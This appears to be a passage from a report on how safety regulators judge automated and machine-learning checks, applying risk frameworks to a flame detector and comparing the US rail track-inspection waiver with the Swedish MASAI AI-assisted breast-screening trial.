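These frameworks rest on different ideas of acceptable risk. The simplest is an absolute target, but some principle is needed to set the limit. TR 5469 lists minimum endogenous mortality (MEM) as one possible principle, which compares the risk from a new technology with the death rate of healthy young people, the lowest of any age group. The European railway standard EN 50126 uses MEM to derive a limit of about 10⁻⁵ deaths per person per year for a single system.

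Suppose a fire starts once every ten years at the flame detector's site, and an undetected fire would kill the one worker there. With a pfd of 10⁻³, the detector meets its pfd target, but the worker's risk of death is 10⁻⁴ a year, ten times the MEM limit.

In Britain, owners whose systems meet a fixed target must still reduce risk until it is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). They have to adopt a further safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. If a second sensor at the site cut the joint failure probability to 10⁻⁴, it would prevent 9 × 10⁻⁵ deaths a year. At £2 million for each death prevented, this reduction is worth £180 a year. The owner would probably have to add a sensor costing £500 a year, but might not have to add one costing £5,000 a year.

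Under a third approach, a new system need only be no worse than the one it replaces. French railway rules and the FDA's test of substantial equivalence are examples. Dong and colleagues suggest checking targets for learned systems against the performance of a conventional system or a human. The new flame detector would be a clear improvement if the site's old one missed one fire in 200, but if the old one missed only one in 5,000, the claim for the new one would be too weak even though it reached SIL 3.

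Each quarterly release should be compared with a fixed reference version, because comparing it with the previous release would allow reliability to decline gradually. If each release's pfd were 5% higher than the last, a difference too small for any practical test to detect at this pfd, the pfd would reach about seven times its original value after 40 releases. US law has a similar safeguard for medical devices: a maker that claims equivalence to a device with a change control plan must compare its product with the version the FDA originally authorised, not a later update.

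### The same claim under each framework

None of these documents rules on the flame detector. The table infers how an assessor would probably treat the same pfd claim and update schedule for a comparable component in each field:

| Framework | Claim of a pfd below 10⁻³ at 99% confidence | Quarterly updates |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508, 2010 edition | Refuse if the 4,603 tests are the main evidence | Require analysis and new verification of each release |
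| IEC 61508 draft with TS 22440 | Limit to Class II systems that meet the additional requirements | Allow offline retraining, but verify each release |
| ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 | Accept as part of an argument based on risk to road users | Require a renewed argument for each significant change |
| UL 4600 | Accept as part of a safety case | Accept with monitoring and an updated safety case |
| Aviation | Refuse for Pai's sign detector, because the limit is five times stricter | Require approval of each changed version |
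| US nuclear policy | Limit, because the claim does not cover a fault shared by all channels | Require a review of how each change affects shared failures |
| ONR | Accept only with good evidence about development, otherwise limit to about 10⁻¹ | Require tests of each final version |
| FDA | Accept as performance evidence if it suits the device's use and risks | Accept changes within an authorised plan |

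The maker could avoid most of these obstacles by claiming less, as the owner of the robot cell could after adding the pressure mat. Suppose the site adds a conventional heat sensor with a pfd of 10⁻² and its own connection to the valve. If the two fail independently, the flame detector needs a pfd of only 10⁻¹ for a joint failure probability of 10⁻³. Each quarterly release would then need 44 clean test fires for 99% confidence instead of 4,603, although someone would still have to look for fires that both might miss. If the heat sensor had a pfd below 10⁻³, the site could rely on it alone and use the flame detector only as an extra precaution. The detector would then belong at level C in TR 5469, and its maker could update it without supporting a pfd of 10⁻³ each time.

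## Two cases in which automation replaced part of a human check

Some US railroads now inspect track by eye half as often, because instruments on trains also measure it. In south-western Sweden, a breast-screening programme used an AI system to select the X-rays that one radiologist could read instead of two. Only the Swedish system clearly relies on machine learning, but the safety of both depends on how often the person and the machine miss the same problem.

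### What the track instruments measure

The Association of American Railroads' *Enhancing Rail Safety Through Automated Track Inspections* (2025), a fact sheet from the freight railroads' trade body, describes lasers and cameras that are mounted on locomotives or rail cars. They measure the track's geometry, such as the distance between the rails, their alignment and the height of one rail relative to the other. The instruments can find deviations too small for an inspector to see, and they measure the track under the weight of a train.

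An inspector looks for many other things, including cracked joints, loose fasteners, rotten ties (the beams under the rails), blocked drains and damaged switches. The railroads accept that people are better at inspecting switches and spotting vegetation. They argue that the instruments also detect bad ties, spikes and ballast, because these usually distort the track geometry. But the instruments can detect these defects only after they have moved the rails.

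The equipment is hardly a learned system. The defect counts that determine whether a railroad may inspect less come from a few measurements, each compared with a written limit, and a qualified person reviews the results. Stephens (2025), in *AAR seeks FRA permission to scale back visual track inspections*, says that Canadian National's inspection boxcars also use AI, and railroads may send the regulator extra data from vision systems. The counts include neither the AI's output nor this extra data. The rail case is therefore useful mainly as an example of replacing one check with another that finds different faults.

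### From trials to a national waiver

Railroads may run the instruments as often as they like, but they need permission from the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) to do fewer visual inspections. In 2018 the agency let the largest railroads try this, and in January 2021 it gave one of them, BNSF, a waiver to continue on more routes. It refused a similar request from Norfolk Southern in 2022 and then ended the remaining trials. It also refused to extend BNSF's waiver to further lines, but in 2023 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, found the agency's reasons inadequate.

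An advisory group of railroads, unions and officials met 11 times to review the trials and closed in March 2024 without agreement. One difficulty was that several railroads had never reduced their visual inspections below the legal minimum during the trials, so their results came from adding an automated check to the required human ones.

In April 2025 the railroads asked for a national waiver, which the FRA partly granted on 5 December. The FRA allowed one visual inspection a week instead of two, provided that instruments measured the track every month. The railroads had proposed 72 hours for dealing with ordinary geometry defects and 48 hours for serious ones, but the FRA required them to protect trains from ordinary defects within 24 hours of notification, for example by lowering the speed limit, and from serious ones immediately. The time allowed starts only when a qualified person has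 validated the data. A defect is ordinary if the track would comply with the rules at a speed limit one class lower, and serious if the limit would have to drop by two or more classes.

Union Pacific began on 29 March 2026 and BNSF's southern lines followed a week later, according to BMWED, the track workers' union. BMWED's *CSX-T Moves Forward with ATI Waiver Implementation* (2026) reports that CSX chose to start on 1 July with 4,516 miles of track. Norfolk Southern's line through Altoona, Pennsylvania, came under the waiver on 2 August.

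### What fewer geometry defects can prove

Stephens reports that the railroads' main evidence is a 92% drop in the "defect ratio" on track in the trials and waivers, from 3.08 to 0.24. The railroads also say that in BNSF's trial the instruments found 200 geometry defects for every one that inspectors found. The trade body's fact sheet shortens this to "200 times more defects", which leaves out that the count covered only geometry.

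The falling ratio is good evidence that railroads repaired what the instruments found. It cannot show what happened to a loose bolt or a cracked joint, because the instruments do not count these. For such defects the visual inspection is the main check, and halving its frequency leaves them in place for longer. If inspections are *T* days apart and each one finds the defect with probability *q*, independently of the others, the defect lasts on average

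*T* · (1/*q* − 1/2)

days. With *q* at one half, that is about 5 days with two inspections a week, 10.5 days with one, and 23 days with the two a month that the railroads requested. The geometry figures could improve by 92% while all of this was happening.

Nor does the ratio count geometry defects that both checks miss. If an inspector overlooks a dip in the track and the instruments record it wrongly, neither report contains it. An assessor can sometimes estimate such joint misses from the number of defects that both checks found, if the checks err independently. The railroads' filings before their waivers began offer little to work with:

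| Railroad | Defects found by inspectors | Geometry defects among them | Defects found by instruments |
|---|---|---|---|
| BNSF | 7,142 | 156 | 719 |
| Union Pacific | 645 | 16 | 35 |
| CSX (April 2026) | 252 | 0 | 60 |

These are BMWED's summaries of the filings. At CSX the two checks had no geometry defects in common, so this method gives no estimate. The instruments found about five geometry defects for each one that inspectors found at BNSF, and about two at Union Pacific. Both ratios are far below 200. The comparison with the earlier trial is rough, since years of repairs may have changed the track and BMWED says the instruments reported some defects repeatedly.

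CSX's figures also suggest that the waiver's defect limit may give little protection. Its instruments found 60 defects in 26,730 miles of testing, or 0.22 per 100 miles, while the limit is 2.0. The rate would have to rise ninefold before CSX had to restore the second weekly inspection. CSX also put all 40 of its participating subdivisions into one reporting group. If they are equally long and 39 of them stay as they were, the last could reach about 70 defects per 100 miles before the group exceeded 2.0, although the separate limit on serious defects might apply sooner.

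### The unions' figures and the replies

BMWED says that the instruments can detect only 26% of track defects and that only a person can find the other 74%. Elsewhere on the same page, it gives the 74% as a share of the defects that inspectors found, which is a different quantity because it leaves out defects that only the instruments can detect. This share also fits poorly with the BNSF filing, in which geometry defects made up just 2% of the inspectors' finds.

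The union makes a similar argument from the first month of reduced inspections. BMWED's *AAR Told Congress to Follow the Data. We Did* (2026), a letter of 10 June, reports that people found 3,573 defects and instruments found 454. The union's web page gives figures for BNSF's southern lines and Union Pacific that add up to about 3,170 and 247. In both sets, people found many more defects than instruments did, which is expected because people look for many more kinds. The figures show that visual inspection is still necessary, which the railroads don't deny, but not how many defects a weekly inspection finds too late.

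Some of the union's other findings are more troubling. BNSF reported over 1,000 untested miles and Union Pacific over 100, although the case for inspecting less depends on the monthly run. Three Union Pacific routes exceeded the limit for serious defects in the first month and, under the waiver, should have returned to two visual inspections a week. The letter also mentions three derailments on Union Pacific's waiver lines, but without knowing their causes or the usual number for those lines, we can't infer much about inspection from them.

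The railroads also claim that fewer visual inspections mean fewer injured inspectors and earlier detection of defects. CSX declined to collect the optional data that would test these claims. The union says people found defects after the instruments had passed over the same track. This is weak evidence about earlier detection, because the defects may have been kinds the instruments don't measure, or may have appeared after the instruments passed.

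After an Amtrak derailment killed three people at Joplin, Montana, in 2021, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates major accidents, also opposed replacing inspectors. Larsen and Titus, two senior Democrats on the House transportation committee, quoted its view that automated inspections "should not be used to supplant an inspector physically examining a track". *Transportation Labor Opposes Rail Industry's Dangerous Push to Weaken Track Inspections* (2025), a statement by the Transportation Trades Department, a union federation, cites the same NTSB report.

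But Joplin also shows the weakness of visual inspection. According to The Independent's *Rail regulators accused of ignoring safety recommendations after shocking number of accidents*, the NTSB found that BNSF's inspector had probably missed defects because of his workload. The railroads say the instruments will let them send inspectors to the places that need them most. This would solve the workload problem if the railroads kept the same number of inspectors, which the waiver doesn't require.

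Roll Call's *Surface transportation bill approved by House committee* (2026) reports that the House committee voted 35 to 31 in May 2026 to require human inspections. Its chairman, Sam Graves, defended the instruments because they find problems "invisible to the naked eye", which is true of some geometry defects but irrelevant to a loose bolt. The wider transportation bill was still unfinished in November, when Davis (2026) urged Congress to abandon it in *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027*.

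### The derailments near Altoona

Freight trains derailed five times in 2026 on Norfolk Southern's tracks in Blair County, which includes Altoona. It is tempting to blame the waiver, but the dates and the railroad's account of its inspections don't support this:

| Date | Before or after 2 August, when the waiver took effect | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| 6 February | Before | One of these two had a mechanical cause and the other a track problem |
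| 7 March | Before | See above |
| 11 August | After | The railroad was still looking into the cause the next day |
| 23 October | After | A congressman asked for an investigation of the cause |
| 1 December | After | Five cars left the rails and nobody was hurt |

The causes of the first two come from WPSU's *Third train derailment this year near Horseshoe Curve* (2026), which notes that Norfolk Southern itself reported them to the FRA. The NTSB did not investigate the August derailment, and the FRA investigates only accidents that meet strict criteria, such as a death or serious injury.

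More importantly, the Altoona Mirror's *Norfolk Southern* (2026) reported on 30 October that the railroad said it had not reduced visual inspections in the region and was using the instruments only as an addition. If this is correct, fewer inspections cannot have caused the August or October derailment. However, the statement is the railroad's own, and it came too early to cover December. Inspection records would show whether it was true and whether it still held in December.

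The county still had an unusual number of derailments in 2026. In *Norfolk Southern cars derail again in Altoona*, Kibler (2026) counts 20 there since 2014. Five were in 2026, which leaves 15 in the previous 12 years, or 1.25 a year. If derailments occurred at random at that rate, about 1% of years would have five or more. Among the many counties with busy railways, a few will have such a year by chance. But the local congressman, John Joyce, asked the railroad a good question, reported in Kibler's *Joyce wants answers on string of railroad mishaps* (2026), about why its routine inspections had not identified the risk. If the track caused the derailments, inspections at the full frequency had missed the problem too.

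### The Swedish breast-screening trial

In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read each woman's X-rays and discuss any case that either finds suspicious. Both channels of this redundant safeguard are people. The MASAI trial tested a version in which an AI system, Transpara 1.7, first gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and the system also marked suspicious areas on the images for examinations with higher scores.

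Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this arrangement or to ordinary double reading. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023) published *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI)*, a planned safety analysis of the first 80,000 women. They found no drop in the number of cancers detected, so the trial continued.

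Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) gave the full screening results in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI)*. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) added two years of follow-up in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading without AI in the MASAI study*. Together they report:

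| | With AI | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Healthy women recalled for more tests | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Cancers found between screenings | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers. However, 23 of the 76 extra cancers had not spread beyond the ducts or lobules where they began, and some cancers of this kind never become dangerous. Finding more cancers may therefore also mean treating more women who would never have become ill.

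### Interval cancers as a measure of joint misses

An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due, usually because the woman has noticed a symptom. If the tumour was visible on the earlier X-ray, the screening missed it. Interval cancers therefore reveal some failures that neither the radiologist nor the AI system reported. The railroads' defect counts contain nothing comparable. Swedish health records can link a later diagnosis to the earlier examination even if nobody flagged the image at the time.

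Counting them also avoids having to estimate how much the two channels' errors overlap, which is hard when the radiologist sees the AI score. A low score could make the radiologist less careful with the images the system misjudged, and the trial's result includes any such effect.

The interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate with double reading, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end was below 1.20, the limit set in the trial's plan, so AI met the test for non-inferiority, meaning it was not worse than double reading by more than an agreed margin. The trial did not show that AI reduced interval cancers, because a difference of 11 cancers could easily be due to chance.

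Some interval cancers were not misses, because the tumours grew so fast that nothing was visible at screening. Suppose that only 20 of the 93 in the double-reading group had been visible. A 20% rise in interval cancers would mean about 19 more, and if all of these had been visible, misses would nearly have doubled. The 20% margin could therefore have allowed a much larger percentage rise in misses. Independent radiologists could narrow the uncertainty by re-reading the screening images without knowing which group they came from.

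The count also leaves out slow-growing tumours that both checks missed and that caused no symptoms within two years. The next round of screening should find many of these.

For the same reason, the trial's figures for sensitivity, the share of known cancers that screening found, need careful interpretation. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% with double reading. If all 76 extra cancers had been harmless and AI had not found them, its sensitivity would have been 76.2%, and its advantage would have shrunk from almost seven percentage points to about two.

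### Later versions and other populations

More than four years passed between the first woman's enrolment and the publication of the interval cancer results. A maker can release several new models in that time, but the trial is direct evidence only about the model it tested. A later model might find more cancers overall but give low scores to a type of cancer that single readers also tend to overlook.

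Repeating the trial for each release is impractical, and routine monitoring is slow. Suppose a programme screens 50,000 women a year and expects 80 interval cancers among them over the following two years. If a new release raised the expected number to 96, an alarm set at 96 would detect the change only about half the time, and it would go off about 5% of the time even with no change. The programme would not have the full count until three years after the release.

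Replaying stored X-rays through the new release is much faster. The set should include cancers found at screening as well as interval cancers, because a set made only of the old model's failures would make the new model look better than it is. Even a good replay leaves out the radiologists, who may react differently to the new scores.

The trial took place in one part of Sweden, with one AI system and one type of X-ray machine. Another country may have different machines, less experienced readers or a different mix of ages and breast densities. It may also already use only one reader, so the trial's comparison with double reading wouldn't apply. A programme could start by running the AI alongside two radiologists who don't see its scores. This would show how many cancers are in the scans that would lose their second reader, but not how a single reader would behave after seeing a low score.

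### How the two cases compare

| | Track inspection | Breast screening |
|---|---|---|
| What was reduced | Visual inspections, from two a week to one | The second reading, for scores 1 to 9 |
| Main measurement | Geometry defects per 100 miles | Cancers found at and between screenings |
| Comparison | Mostly the same track before the change | Women assigned at random to double reading |
| Who bears a wrong estimate | Train crews, passengers and people near the line | Women whose cancer is found late |
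| Return to the old check | Automatic above a defect limit | A decision by the programme |

The two cases differ most in their comparison groups. Railroads choose which lines take part, so a good result may reflect good track rather than automation. The FRA could ask railroads to propose twice as many lines as they need, then choose half at random to take part. Derailments would be too rare to give a quick answer, but within a year the FRA could compare the defects found since then on the two sets of lines.

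Railroads could also look directly for defects that both checks missed. After both checks had covered a line, a separate team could closely inspect a random sample of it. If the team found no dangerous defect in 1,000 miles, the railroad could be 95% confident that the line had fewer than 0.3 per 100 miles, assuming the team missed nothing.

Both a railroad and a clinic can restore the old check quickly if they have kept enough trained people. The clinic also keeps the X-rays, so if a release turns out to be faulty, radiologists can reread the examinations that only one person read and recall women whose cancer was missed. A railroad can review its stored measurements in the same way, but it can't inspect the bolts as they were last month.
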